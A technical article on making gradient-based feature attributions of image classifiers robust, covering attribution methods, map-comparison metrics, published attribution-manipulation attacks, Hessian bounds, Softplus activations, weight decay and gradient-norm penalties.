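# Training neural networks for smooth gradients to make feature attributions robust

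## Gradient attributions and how small input changes alter them

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each input feature mattered to it. For an image classifier, the features are pixels, and a saliency map displays the scores as an image in which brighter pixels mattered more. Many of these methods compute the scores from the network's gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each feature. These gradient methods take little compute and don't change the model. But *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) showed that someone can alter an image imperceptibly and get a very different map, even though the network's prediction stays the same. One response is to train the network so that its gradient changes slowly from one input to the next. Judging whether such training works requires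 knowing what the attributions are, how to compare two of them, and how an attacker can change one.

### Three attributions built on the input gradient

A classifier gives the class it predicts a score g(x), where x = (x₁, …, x_d) lists the input features. This score is usually the logit, the network's output for that class before the softmax function turns all class scores into probabilities. The input gradient ∇g(x) is the vector of partial derivatives ∂g/∂xᵢ. Its i-th entry is the rate at which the score changes when feature i changes slightly and the other features stay fixed.

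The plain-gradient attribution is the input gradient itself, or its absolute values. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justified it by analogy with a linear model. If the score is w·x + b, the size of each weight indicates how important the corresponding pixel is. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function whose weights are the input gradient. They took absolute values, kept the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel, and ranked the pixels by the result. Computing the gradient requires only one backward pass through the network.

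Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by its feature's value, giving xᵢ · ∂g/∂xᵢ. In a linear model, this product is exactly what the feature contributes to the score.

Both attributions go wrong where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature example, f(x) = 1 − relu(1 − x), where relu(z) = max(z, 0) is the rectified linear unit, a very common activation function. As x goes from 0 to 2 the output rises from 0 to 1. But f is flat beyond x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero and the only feature in the model gets no credit for the change. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline x̄, an input that stands for the absence of information (a black image, say), and averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

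IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂xᵢ (x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα

In the example, with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 on half of the line and 0 on the other half. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the feature gets an attribution of 1, the whole change in g. The attributions always add up to g(x) − g(x̄), a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral.

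Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that their method is the only one that satisfies a short list of axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and it offers other sets of axioms that do identify the method uniquely. The dispute does not affect the formula or completeness, both of which *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) restates unchanged.

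### How fast the gradient changes

All three attributions depend on ∇g, so their stability depends on how quickly ∇g changes as x moves. The input Hessian H describes this. It is the d × d matrix of second derivatives, Hᵢⱼ = ∂²g/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, and for a small change δ to the input

∇g(x + δ) − ∇g(x) ≈ Hδ.

"Curvature" can refer to either of two measures of the size of the Hessian H. The Frobenius norm ‖H‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and the spectral norm ‖H‖₂ is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue. For a Hessian with 3 and −4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the Frobenius norm is 5 and the spectral norm is 4. To first order, an input step of length ε changes the gradient by at most ε‖H‖₂, and a step along the eigenvector for the largest-magnitude eigenvalue reaches this bound.

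A large change in the gradient need not change how the attribution map looks, though. Ghorbani and colleagues analysed a single unit, S = q(w·x), where q is a smooth nonlinear function. If an attacker moves every feature by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, every entry of the gradient changes by the same relative amount, and for weight vectors of fixed Euclidean norm that amount tends to grow with the number of features. They see this as part of why attributions for high-dimensional inputs such as photographs are fragile. But the gradient of this model is q′(w·x)·w, which is always a multiple of w, so the perturbation scales all the scores by the same factor and leaves the relative importance of the features unchanged.

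### Comparing two maps

People almost never look at raw attributions. Joo, Jeong and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment* that software conventionally rescales a map to pixel values between 0 and 255 before displaying it, and that attackers usually rescale maps too. Ghorbani and colleagues divided each map by the sum of its scores so that a change of scale would not count as a change of explanation. A comparison should therefore measure the direction of the attribution vector, or the ranking of its entries, and not the vector's length.

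Four measures are commonly used to compare attribution maps. Two example maps of four features, u = (4, 3, 2, 1) and v = (1, 2, 3, 4), have the same total but rank the features in opposite order.

| Measure | What it computes | Value for u and v |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), the cosine of the angle between the maps | 20/30 ≈ 0.67 |
| Pearson correlation | the same, after subtracting from each map its own mean | −5/5 = −1 |
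| Structural similarity (SSIM) | agreement in mean, spread and pattern inside small windows | −1 |
| Top-k overlap | share of the k highest-scoring features that the maps have in common | 0 for k = 2, 2/3 for k = 3 |

For SSIM, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, slide a 7 × 7 window over both maps and average. Inside a window with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σᵤᵥ, the value is

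(2μᵤμᵥ)(2σᵤᵥ) / ((μᵤ² + μᵥ²)(σᵤ² + σᵥ²)),

apart from small constants that keep the denominator away from zero. The table treats the four numbers as one window and leaves the constants out.

The cosine of 0.67 can be misleading. When all scores are positive, as they are after taking absolute values, two maps cannot be more than 90 degrees apart, so even a perfect reversal of the ranking can look like moderate agreement. Pearson correlation does not have this problem. SSIM depends on scale. Doubling v moves it from −1 to −0.64 but leaves the other three measures unchanged, so the maps have to be put on a common scale before SSIM is computed. Top-k overlap depends heavily on k, as the last row shows.

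### A network with two units

One unit can only stretch its gradient. Two are enough to turn it. Dombrowski and colleagues (2020) use the network

g(x) = relu(w₁·x) + relu(w₂·x), with w₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and w₂ = (1, −1)/√2.

At the point (0, −t), for any t above 0, the first unit receives −t/√2 and is off, while the second receives t/√2 and is on. The output is t/√2 and the gradient is w₂. At (0, t), the first unit is on and the second is off, so the output is again t/√2 but the gradient is w₁. The two gradients are perpendicular because w₁·w₂ = 0. Since the points are 2t apart, an arbitrarily small move can turn the plain gradient by 90 degrees and leave the output unchanged.

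This pair of points fools only the signed gradient. The absolute values are the same at both, and so is gradient times input. A third point with the same output, (t/2, 0), where both units are on, upsets those as well:

| Point | Output | Gradient | Absolute values, scaled to sum to 1 | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −t) | t/√2 | (1, −1)/√2 | (½, ½) | (0, t/√2) |
| (t/2, 0) | t/√2 | (√2, 0) | (1, 0) | (t/√2, 0) |
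| (0, t) | t/√2 | (1, 1)/√2 | (½, ½) | (0, t/√2) |

Gradient times input gives all the credit to feature 1 in the second row and to feature 2 in the third. Integrated gradients with the origin as baseline gives the same numbers as the last column, because the gradient is constant along any straight line from the origin.

The Hessian of this network is zero wherever it exists. The gradient changes only on the lines where a unit switches on or off, and there it jumps and has no derivative. A deep ReLU network has many such boundaries. Ghorbani and colleagues give the same intuition for why real classifiers are fragile, which is that an input near a boundary is a short step away from a region with a quite different gradient.

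### Searching for the change

In a network with thousands of inputs nobody can read the boundaries off the weights, so an attacker has to search. An attribution attack is an optimisation problem over the perturbation δ. Ghorbani and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2019, posed it in untargeted form, where the attacker only wants the new attribution I(x + δ) to differ from the old one:

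maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and the same predicted class at x and x + δ.

Here ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and D measures dissimilarity. Different choices of D give different attacks. The top-k attack lowers the total score of the k features that originally ranked highest. The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible. Another variant raises the scores inside a region the attacker picks.

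The attacker computes the gradient of D with respect to the image, moves every pixel value by 0.5 in the direction of the gradient's sign, clips the result so that no pixel differs from the original by more than ε, and repeats this 300 times. The attack returns the intermediate image with the largest D among those that still get the original label. Because D depends on the input gradient, its own gradient involves second derivatives, which are zero in a ReLU network. The attack therefore computes its steps on a copy of the network that replaces ReLU with Softplus, (1/β)·log(1 + e^(βz)), a smooth function that approaches ReLU as β grows. The resulting images also work against the original ReLU network.

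The experiments used 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and a pre-trained SqueezeNet, a small image classifier. The attribution methods were the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes scores backwards through the layers relative to a reference input. The top-k and mass-centre attacks were about equally effective by top-1000 overlap and by rank correlation (the Pearson correlation of the two rankings), and both changed the attributions far more than random perturbations of the same size. The mass-centre attack changed the maps more visibly. Predicted labels stayed the same and confidence barely changed. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three to attack, but its maps still changed. In one example of the region variant, with ε = 8, the network still classified the image as a trailer truck, but the saliency had moved to a cloud above the truck.

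Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, asked for more. Their attacker chooses a complete target map hᵗ in advance and minimises

‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖G(x′) − G(x)‖²

over the altered image x′, where h is the attribution, G is the vector of outputs for all classes, and γ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term is a stricter demand than keeping the label. A user who compared the full list of class probabilities before and after would find next to nothing.

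The experiment used VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet. For each of six attribution methods, 100 random images were altered, each with a target map taken from a second random image. The search ran for 500 to 1,500 steps of gradient descent, again with Softplus during the search and ReLU for the final check. The six methods were the three gradient attributions plus guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and pattern attribution, which all modify the backward pass. Every image kept its classification, and the median change in the output vector was on the order of 0.001. The new maps closely resembled their targets by mean squared error, SSIM and Pearson correlation, while the altered photographs stayed very similar to the originals. In one case, the map for a picture of a dog became the map for a picture of a cat. Results were comparable on ResNet-18,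 AlexNet and DenseNet-121, and the attack also worked on CIFAR-10, a dataset of much smaller images.

The attack also works on later models. In 2022, Joo and colleagues repeated it on a ResNet-18 that already used Softplus in place of ReLU, changing each pixel value by at most 2 levels out of 255. They then restored each original image's pixels onto a blank image in order of attribution and averaged the probability the network gave to the true class. For plain-gradient maps on CIFAR-10, the average was 40.8% when the order came from the clean image and 31.7% when it came from the attacked one. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it fell from 39.8% to 29.8%. So the attack changed how the maps looked and also made them worse guides to what the network responds to.

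A network's predictions can be stable under small input changes while its gradient attributions are not, because the gradient can change direction while the output stays the same. The gradient at x is perpendicular to the surface of inputs that share x's output. An attacker who moves the input along that surface leaves the output unchanged, but the gradient turns quickly if the surface is sharply curved. Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) bounded the change in the normalised gradient in terms of the surface's curvature. Ghorbani and colleagues argued, from a two-layer model and measurements on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, that the direction that changes the attribution fastest can be at right angles to the direction that changes the prediction fastest.

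### Random noise is a weaker test

Attributions also change under random noise. In the SqueezeNet experiment, randomly adding or subtracting 8 brightness levels at every pixel left an average overlap of under 30% among the top 1,000 pixels for all three attribution methods. The overall shape of the maps stayed much the same, so the noise was less damaging than an attack despite the low overlap. The noise reshuffled scores locally, and top-1,000 overlap is sensitive to such changes.

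Dombrowski and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of noise more broadly. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the input range to the test images, and computed the Pearson correlation between the attribution maps before and after adding the noise. The average correlation was 0.32 for the plain gradient, 0.44 for gradient times input, 0.53 for integrated gradients, 0.78 for guided backpropagation and 0.91 for LRP. They call the noisy images "adversarially perturbed", which is misleading because they added random noise and did not search for a perturbation.

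A low correlation under noise is good evidence that an attribution method is fragile, but a high correlation is poor evidence that it is safe. LRP scores 0.91, yet the targeted attack of 2019 steered LRP maps to chosen targets on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, although the networks differed, so the comparison is loose. The Hessian H shows why the two tests can disagree. With d input features, a random step of length ε changes the gradient by about ε‖H‖_F/√d, whereas the worst step changes it by ε‖H‖₂. If a single eigenvalue dominates, the worst step changes the gradient about √d times as much as a random one, which is about 390 times for a 224 × 224 colour photograph with its 150,528 features. Real Hessians will be less dominated by one eigenvalue, but an attacker can search for the few directions that change the gradient most, and random noise will mostly miss them.

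### When an attribution serves as evidence

This fragility matters more when attributions are used for more than debugging. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed using them to show doctors which part of a medical image led to a network's recommendation. If a doctor relies on such a map to decide where to take a biopsy, a fragile map could lead them to the wrong place even when the network's diagnosis is right.

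In credit decisions, an explanation can become evidence in a dispute. Suppose the law requires a lender to explain why its model refused a loan, and the lender provides an attribution over the applicant's data. Dombrowski and colleagues (2020) describe how either side could abuse this. An applicant can alter the input slightly so that the attribution highlights a feature the lender is not allowed to use, which makes the decision look discriminatory. The lender can manipulate the model so that the attribution hides a decision's reliance on race or sex. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, argue on theoretical grounds that someone who controls training can manipulate explanations arbitrarily. Training for smooth gradients defends only against the applicant's manipulation, because it depends on whoever trains the model being honest.

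Even when everyone involved is honest, two applicants with almost identical records could get the same score but quite different reasons for it. Ghorbani and colleagues attribute this to the network rather than the attribution method, and I find no way around their argument in the mathematics above. The gradients at x and x + δ correctly measure the network's sensitivity at each point, but the network behaves differently at the two points. They therefore suggested constraining the network's nonlinearity during training.

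## Choosing the model output, activation function and weight decay

Before adding a penalty for unsteady gradients, someone training a classifier has to choose which output the attribution will differentiate, which activation function to use, and how much weight decay to apply. Weight decay is a standard training term that pulls every weight towards zero. These choices add almost no computation, and the first two determine whether a penalty on the Hessian can have any effect.

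### The logits of a ReLU network have zero Hessian

Like the two-unit network above, any ReLU network is piecewise linear. The Hessian of its logits is zero everywhere except at the kinks, where a unit switches on or off and the Hessian is undefined. A Hessian penalty on the logits would therefore be zero at practically every training image, whatever the weights, and would have no effect on training. The gradient can still jump at a kink, so a zero penalty does not mean the gradient is stable.

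In 2020, Dombrowski and colleagues accounted for the kinks in ReLU by treating its second derivative as a Dirac delta, an idealised spike of zero width and unit area. Adding up the spikes along a path of constant output gives the total change in the gradient. They bound the square of that change by the number of kinks on the path times the product of the squared Frobenius norms of all the weight matrices. Smaller weights therefore lower this bound, even for ReLU. The bound is weak, though. The gradient of a ReLU network is never longer than the product of its weight norms, so two gradients can differ by at most twice that product, which is a tighter limit once the path crosses more than four kinks.

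### Logit, log-probability or loss

Let z_k be the logit of class k, p_k its softmax probability, c the predicted class and y the correct one. The log-probability of the predicted class is log p_c = z_c − log Σₖ exp(z_k), and the usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −log p_y. When the prediction is correct, their gradients differ only in sign. Computing the loss requires the correct label, which is available in training but usually not when someone asks for an explanation.

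| Output | Input gradient | Hessian between kinks of a ReLU network | Effect on the gradient of adding q(x) to every logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit z_c | ∇z_c | 0 | adds ∇q |
| Log-probability log p_c | ∇z_c − Σₖ p_k∇z_k | −Jᵀ(diag p − ppᵀ)J | none |
| Loss −log p_y | Σₖ p_k∇z_k − ∇z_y | Jᵀ(diag p − ppᵀ)J | none |

The Hessians in the second and third rows take three steps to derive. Inside one linear region the logits are z = Jx + b, where the Jacobian J is a constant matrix with one row of derivatives per class. The derivative of log p_c with respect to the logits is e_c − p, where e_c has a 1 in position c and zeros elsewhere, so the chain rule gives

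∇log p_c = Jᵀ(e_c − p).

Only p varies with x here. The derivative of the softmax probabilities with respect to the logits is the matrix diag p − ppᵀ, and another application of the chain rule gives

H = −Jᵀ(diag p − ppᵀ)J.

The class c has dropped out, so every class has the same Hessian. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) uses a more general version for the negative log-probability, with a second part that contains the second derivatives of the logits. This part is zero between the kinks of a ReLU network. The paper neglects it in smooth networks as well, because its coefficients go to zero as p_c approaches 1. But diag p − ppᵀ goes to zero at the same rate, so we can't tell from confidence alone which part is larger.

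To see how large this Hessian can be, take any vector v of length 1. The number vᵀ(diag p − ppᵀ)v is the variance of a random variable that equals v_k with probability p_k. A variable confined to an interval of width w has variance at most w²/4, and two entries of a unit vector differ by at most √2. The variance is therefore at most ½, and

‖H‖₂ ≤ ½‖J‖₂².

The variance can reach its limit of ½ when two classes each have probability ½. It is much smaller for a confident prediction, because the largest eigenvalue of diag p − ppᵀ is at most 1 − Σₖ p_k², which is under 0.02 when p_c = 0.99.

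Switching from the logit to the log-probability or the loss therefore gives a Hessian penalty some curvature to reduce. As Joo and colleagues note, some earlier methods penalise the Hessian of the loss for this reason, but the kinks, where the function has no derivative, remain. All the curvature in the formula comes from the softmax, so penalising it can affect the kinks only indirectly, for instance by making J smaller.

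Softmax curvature is also a different kind of problem from a kink. The gradient of the log-probability can be rewritten as

∇log p_c = Σ_{k≠c} p_k(∇z_c − ∇z_k),

a sum of comparisons between the predicted class and each of its rivals, weighted by the rivals' probabilities. With two classes the sum has a single term. Inside a linear region its direction is then fixed, and the curvature changes only the length of the map. With three or more classes the direction can turn. Suppose a network gives a picture 98% for dog, 1.5% for wolf and 0.5% for cat. The map mostly shows what separates a dog from a wolf. An input change that swaps the two small probabilities makes it mostly a map of dog against cat, although the network is as sure of the dog as before. The logit's gradient would not change at all within the same region.

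### Logit gradients can change while the classifier stays the same

That steadiness may not be enough reason to choose the logit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that softmax depends only on differences between logits. Adding the same function q(x) to every logit changes each logit's gradient by ∇q but leaves all probabilities and loss values unchanged. Since q is arbitrary, the logit's gradient map is too. They conclude that a single logit's gradient may reveal little about how the network tells classes apart.

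This means an attribution can be robust without explaining anything. Suppose q(x) = a·x for a vector a with a very large norm. The gradient of every logit is then almost parallel to a, for every image and every class. Nearby inputs get nearly identical maps, so the attribution passes any stability test. A Hessian penalty would not prevent this, because a linear function has no curvature. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates a similar effect on VGG19 with ImageNet. Heatmaps computed from the altered network's logits tended to look the same whatever the class, and in one example kept highlighting the upper left corner. The alteration did not change heatmaps computed from the network's probabilities.

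That network was altered on purpose, but ordinary training usually produces logit gradients with recognisable structure. Srinivas and Fleuret found this puzzling because the gradients can change freely without changing the predictions. They hypothesise that the logits also act as a rough model of the data, so that the gradient of the dog logit shows what would make the image a more typical dog picture. If so, the map may be informative, but it doesn't show why the network chose dog over wolf. Cross-entropy itself doesn't constrain the shared function q, so part of any penalty on logits smooths a function that affects no prediction.

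The gradient of the loss can also change a lot while the loss itself barely changes. Srinivas and Fleuret show this by adding a small, rapid ripple, ε·sin(mx), to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 1,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while entries of its gradient can change by 1. A curvature penalty would strongly discourage this ripple, because its second derivative reaches εm² = 1,000. Srinivas and Fleuret also warn that loss gradients are close to zero on inputs the network is confident about, so noise left over from training can easily swamp them. Rescaling such a gradient map for display magnifies the noise along with the signal.

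On balance, the log-probability of the predicted class is the safer output to explain, because its gradient depends only on what the classifier computes. Logit attributions need a separate check that the maps differ between classes. Mehrpanah and colleagues differentiate the log-probability throughout, partly because an attack on a ReLU network then has non-zero second derivatives and needs no Softplus copy. This simplifies testing, but those second derivatives come only from the softmax, so the attack's steps are computed without information about where the ReLU kinks are. The attack may therefore find smaller changes in the attributions than one through a Softplus copy would.

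### Smoothing the kinks with Softplus

The network needs a smooth activation function to remove the kinks. It can be trained from the start with Softplus, (1/β)·log(1 + e^(βz)), the function that attackers use in their copies of the network. The first derivative of Softplus rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and its second derivative peaks at β/4 when z = 0. A larger β concentrates the same change of slope into a narrower band around z = 0.

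In the two-unit network, replacing both ReLUs with Softplus reduces the angle between the gradients at (0, −0.05) and (0, 0.05), where the outputs are still equal. The angle is 90 degrees with ReLU, but with Softplus it is about 87 degrees for β = 100, 20 degrees for β = 10 and 2 degrees for β = 1.

Softplus also gives the logits a Hessian that a penalty can reduce. Srinivas and Fleuret used β = 10 for that reason, because one of their training terms involves second derivatives of a logit. For deeper networks, Dombrowski and colleagues proved a bound. Take a fully connected network with L layers and weight matrices W₁, …, W_L, whose activation function has a first derivative of at most s₁ and a second derivative of at most s₂ in absolute value. Then at every input

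‖H‖_F ≤ s₂ · Σₘ₌₁ᴸ s₁^(L+m−2) · (‖W₁‖² ⋯ ‖Wₘ‖²) · (‖Wₘ₊₁‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖),

with all norms being Frobenius norms. For Softplus, s₁ = 1 and s₂ = β/4.

The m-th term of the sum comes from the curvature of the activation function in layer m. Both derivatives pass through layers 1 to m, so the weight norms of those layers appear squared, while those of later layers appear once. Halving β halves the bound. Halving every weight norm divides the bound by at least 2^(L+1), which is 128 for six layers. If the Hessian norm never exceeds H*, moving the input along a path of length ℓ changes the gradient by at most H*·ℓ.

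The theorem's bound holds for all inputs, including those outside the training set, but it is too loose to be useful as a certificate. One of the six-layer convolutional networks in the same paper has an average weight norm of 11.2 and β = 10. If every layer had that norm, the bound would be in the trillions, while the measured Hessian norm is about 92. The comparison is rough because the theorem assumes fully connected layers, but the gap is far too wide for that to matter. The theorem still gives a reason to expect weight decay and a small β to help.

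### Why β means little without the weights

A small β does not by itself make a network smooth. Two Softplus functions with parameters β₁ and β₂ satisfy

softplus_β₁(z) = (β₂/β₁) · softplus_β₂((β₁/β₂)·z),

so one is a rescaled copy of the other. To turn a network with β = 10 into one with β = 1, multiply the weights of the first layer and the biases of all layers except the last by 10, and divide the weights of the last layer by 10. The new network gives the same output for every input, and its gradients and Hessians are the same too. Anyone who is told only that a network uses β = 1 has learned nothing about its curvature.

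β matters in practice because training does not make this adjustment. Dombrowski and colleagues compared networks they had trained with different values of β and found very similar weight norms. Networks they had rescaled by hand looked different, with higher average weight norms that were spread less evenly over the layers. Weight decay discourages such a rescaling, but it is not the whole explanation. Without any weight decay, going from β = 10 to β = 1 cut the measured Hessian norm from 504 to 59, while the average weight norm only fell from 30.0 to 27.8. The starting weights and the optimiser presumably account for this, so a different initialisation could change what a given β achieves.

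### Weight decay and β on CIFAR-10

The same 2020 paper measured both effects with the CIFAR-10 noise test described earlier, on a small network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers. The table gives test accuracy and the average Pearson correlation between plain-gradient maps before and after adding the noise. None of these networks had a Hessian penalty.

| Weight decay | Activation | Accuracy | Pearson correlation | Average weight norm | Hessian norm |
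|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ReLU | 85.75% | 0.32 | 30.8 | – |
| 5e-5 | ReLU | 86.38% | 0.36 | 23.3 | – |
| 5e-4 | ReLU | 88.63% | 0.45 | 11.4 | – |
| 5e-3 | ReLU | 86.10% | 0.62 | 4.8 | – |
| 1e-2 | ReLU | 81.41% | 0.64 | 3.6 | – |
| 5e-4 | Softplus, β = 10 | 88.84% | 0.49 | 11.2 | 91.7 |
| 5e-4 | Softplus, β = 5 | 88.76% | 0.53 | 11.4 | 59.6 |
| 5e-4 | Softplus, β = 1 | 86.80% | 0.63 | 11.9 | 28.5 |
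| 5e-4 | Softplus, β = 0.5 | 85.36% | 0.67 | 10.6 | 16.8 |

Increasing weight decay up to 5e-4 improved both accuracy and stability. Raising it to 5e-3 lowered accuracy by 2.5 points and increased the correlation by 0.17, while raising it further to 1e-2 lowered accuracy by almost 5 more points and increased the correlation by only 0.02. At a weight decay of 5e-4, softplus with β = 5 increased the correlation by 0.08 without changing accuracy. The correlation exceeded 0.6 with either β = 1 and moderate weight decay or ReLU and strong weight decay, at nearly the same accuracy. Combining β = 0.5 with a weight decay of 5e-3 brought the correlation to 0.85, but accuracy was much lower, at 77.60%.

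Each setting was tested on only one trained network, so differences of a few tenths of a point in accuracy mean little. The paper tested these networks with random noise but did not run an attribution attack on them. In 2022, Joo and colleagues successfully attacked a ResNet-18 that already used Softplus. Laplace noise gave similar results to Gaussian noise, but Softplus helped less when the test turned a few random pixels black or white.

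A smaller Hessian did not reliably mean a steadier attribution map. With weight decay of 5e-3 and β = 10, the Hessian norm was 9.5 and the correlation was 0.64. With weight decay of 5e-4 and β = 1, the Hessian norm was three times as large, but the correlation was almost the same, at 0.63. This is probably because weight decay shrinks the gradient along with the Hessian, and Pearson correlation ignores the gradient's length.

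Weight decay mattered less in later results. Mehrpanah and colleagues examined it separately and found that it affects curvature, but far less than the learning rate does. Their main comparison used no weight decay, so the Softplus results there do not depend on it.

### Training with Softplus or swapping it in afterwards

Retraining a network takes a lot of compute. To avoid it, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues proposed in their 2019 attack paper that the trained ReLU network be kept and ReLU replaced with Softplus only when computing the explanation. The predictions don't change, but the map describes a different function from the one that made the prediction, and the difference grows as β shrinks. At z = 0, ReLU gives 0 and Softplus gives log(2)/β, which is about 0.07 for β = 10 and 0.69 for β = 1. Softplus raises every unit's output by up to that amount, and the error carries into the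 next layer.

Mehrpanah and colleagues tested both approaches with β = 1 on a ResNet-50 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. To measure sensitivity, they scaled the maps from before and after a small input change to length 1 and found the largest distance between them that an attack could produce. The score is this distance minus a very small term for any change in the log-probabilities. It is 0 if the map keeps its direction and 2 if the map reverses.

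| ResNet-50 on Imagenette | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 77% | 0.61 |
| Softplus during training | 75% | 0.10 |
| Softplus swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 |

A score of 0.61 corresponds to a turn of about 35 degrees and 0.10 to about 6 degrees. Training with Softplus therefore made the maps much steadier, and the drop in accuracy was small compared with the reported spread of 3 to 5 points. Swapping Softplus in after training gave a perfect sensitivity score but an accuracy of 10%, which is chance for ten classes. A user who kept the ReLU network for predictions would still have 77% accuracy, but the maps explaining those predictions would come from a network that performs at chance. A sensitivity score should therefore be reported with the accuracy of the exact network that produced the maps. A larger β would presumably reduce accuracy less, but also smooth less.

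A smaller β is not always better. On the ResNet-50, sensitivity got worse around β = 7, and the paper does not explain why. The benefit of training with Softplus also varied with the network and dataset. Sensitivity fell from 0.35 to 0.08 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.27 to 0.15 for a ResNet-34 on STL-10, a dataset with few training images.

Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, normally use GELU, a smooth activation, so they have no ReLU kinks to remove. To measure GELU's effect, Mehrpanah and colleagues also trained transformers with ReLU. On Imagenette, training with GELU instead of ReLU lowered sensitivity from 0.11 to 0.07 and accuracy from 67% to 63%. Swapping GELU into the trained ReLU transformer gave a sensitivity of 0.06 and an accuracy of 59%. This accuracy loss was much smaller than the ResNet-50's, probably because GELU never differs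 from ReLU by more than about 0.17. In smaller transformers on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, training with GELU made almost no difference to sensitivity.

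## Gradient-norm penalties, adversarial training and learning rate

A smooth activation function and small weights limit how fast the gradient can change, but neither measures the gradient during training. A penalty can. The oldest one, the gradient-norm penalty, adds the squared length of the loss's input gradient to the training loss L:

L + λ‖∇ₓL‖².

A larger penalty strength λ favors smaller input gradients over a closer fit to the data. For a correctly classified image, ∇ₓL is the negative gradient of the predicted class's log-probability, so the penalty shrinks the same vector that a user would later view as a saliency map.

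### The double backward pass

Training has to differentiate the penalty with respect to the weights θ, and the penalty already contains a derivative. One training step therefore needs two backward passes:

1. A forward pass computes L for each image in the batch.
2. A backward pass to the pixels computes v = ∇ₓL. The software records the operations of this pass so that it can differentiate them as well.
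3. The program adds λ‖v‖² to L.
4. Another backward pass, through the forward pass and the recorded one, computes the derivative of the sum with respect to θ.

The penalty contributes 2λ(∂²L/∂θ∂x)v to that derivative. The matrix of mixed second derivatives has a row for every weight and a column for every pixel, so it is far too large to store, but step 4 computes only its product with v. Software usually averages the loss over the B images of a batch, which divides each image's gradient by B and its squared norm by B². The same λ can therefore produce a much stronger penalty in one program than in another.

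A ReLU network's logits are piecewise linear in the input, so their Hessian is zero wherever it is defined and a Hessian penalty has nothing to reduce. A gradient-norm penalty can still have an effect. For a network with one hidden layer, g(x) = a·relu(Wx), the gradient with respect to x is Wᵀ(a∘m), where m has a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off, and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. The length of this gradient depends on W and a, so training can shorten it. But m is constant except at the kinks, where a unit switches on or off, so the penalty's derivative with respect to W and a does not account for where the kinks lie.

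Drucker and LeCun (1992) introduced the method in *Improving Generalization Performance Using Double Backpropagation* to improve accuracy on new data, not to explain predictions. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2018) used it to improve explanations in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks by Regularizing their Input Gradients*. The robustness in their title is robustness to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to alter the prediction. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) say the penalty produces more explainable models but criticize its long training time.

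In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) found that the penalty also makes predictions robust at the scale of ImageNet, nearly matching adversarial training when the network has smooth activations, as modern vision transformers do. ReLU networks benefit less, possibly because the information about kinks is missing. However, robust predictions don't guarantee robust attributions.

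### A short gradient can still turn

The penalty does reduce one kind of curvature. Between the kinks of a ReLU network, the Hessian of the loss is Jᵀ(diag p − ppᵀ)J, where J holds the derivatives of the logits and p the softmax probabilities. The gradient of log p_k is Jᵀ(e_k − p). If we average its squared length over the classes, weighting each class by its probability, we get

Σₖ p_k‖∇log p_k‖² = tr(Jᵀ(diag p − ppᵀ)J),

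because Σₖ p_k(e_k − p)(e_k − p)ᵀ = diag p − ppᵀ. The right-hand side is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. None of them is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the biggest one. When the network's probabilities match how often each label really occurs, the penalty with real labels has this same average. A gradient-norm penalty is then a penalty on softmax curvature too. It still does nothing specific about kinks.

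The direction of an attribution, however, depends on how large the change in the gradient is relative to the gradient itself. If a small input step adds a perpendicular change of length 0.1, a gradient of length 1 turns by about 6 degrees, while one of length 0.1 turns by 45 degrees. Shortening the gradient therefore stabilizes the direction only if the changes shrink faster than the gradient does. In the two-unit network from earlier, dividing both weight vectors by 100 divides the squared gradient norm by 10,000, but the gradient still turns by 90 degrees between the same two points.

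Real training has a similar shortcut. The loss gradient shrinks to zero as the predicted probability of the correct class approaches 1, regardless of the gradient's direction, so the penalty has little effect on confidently classified images.

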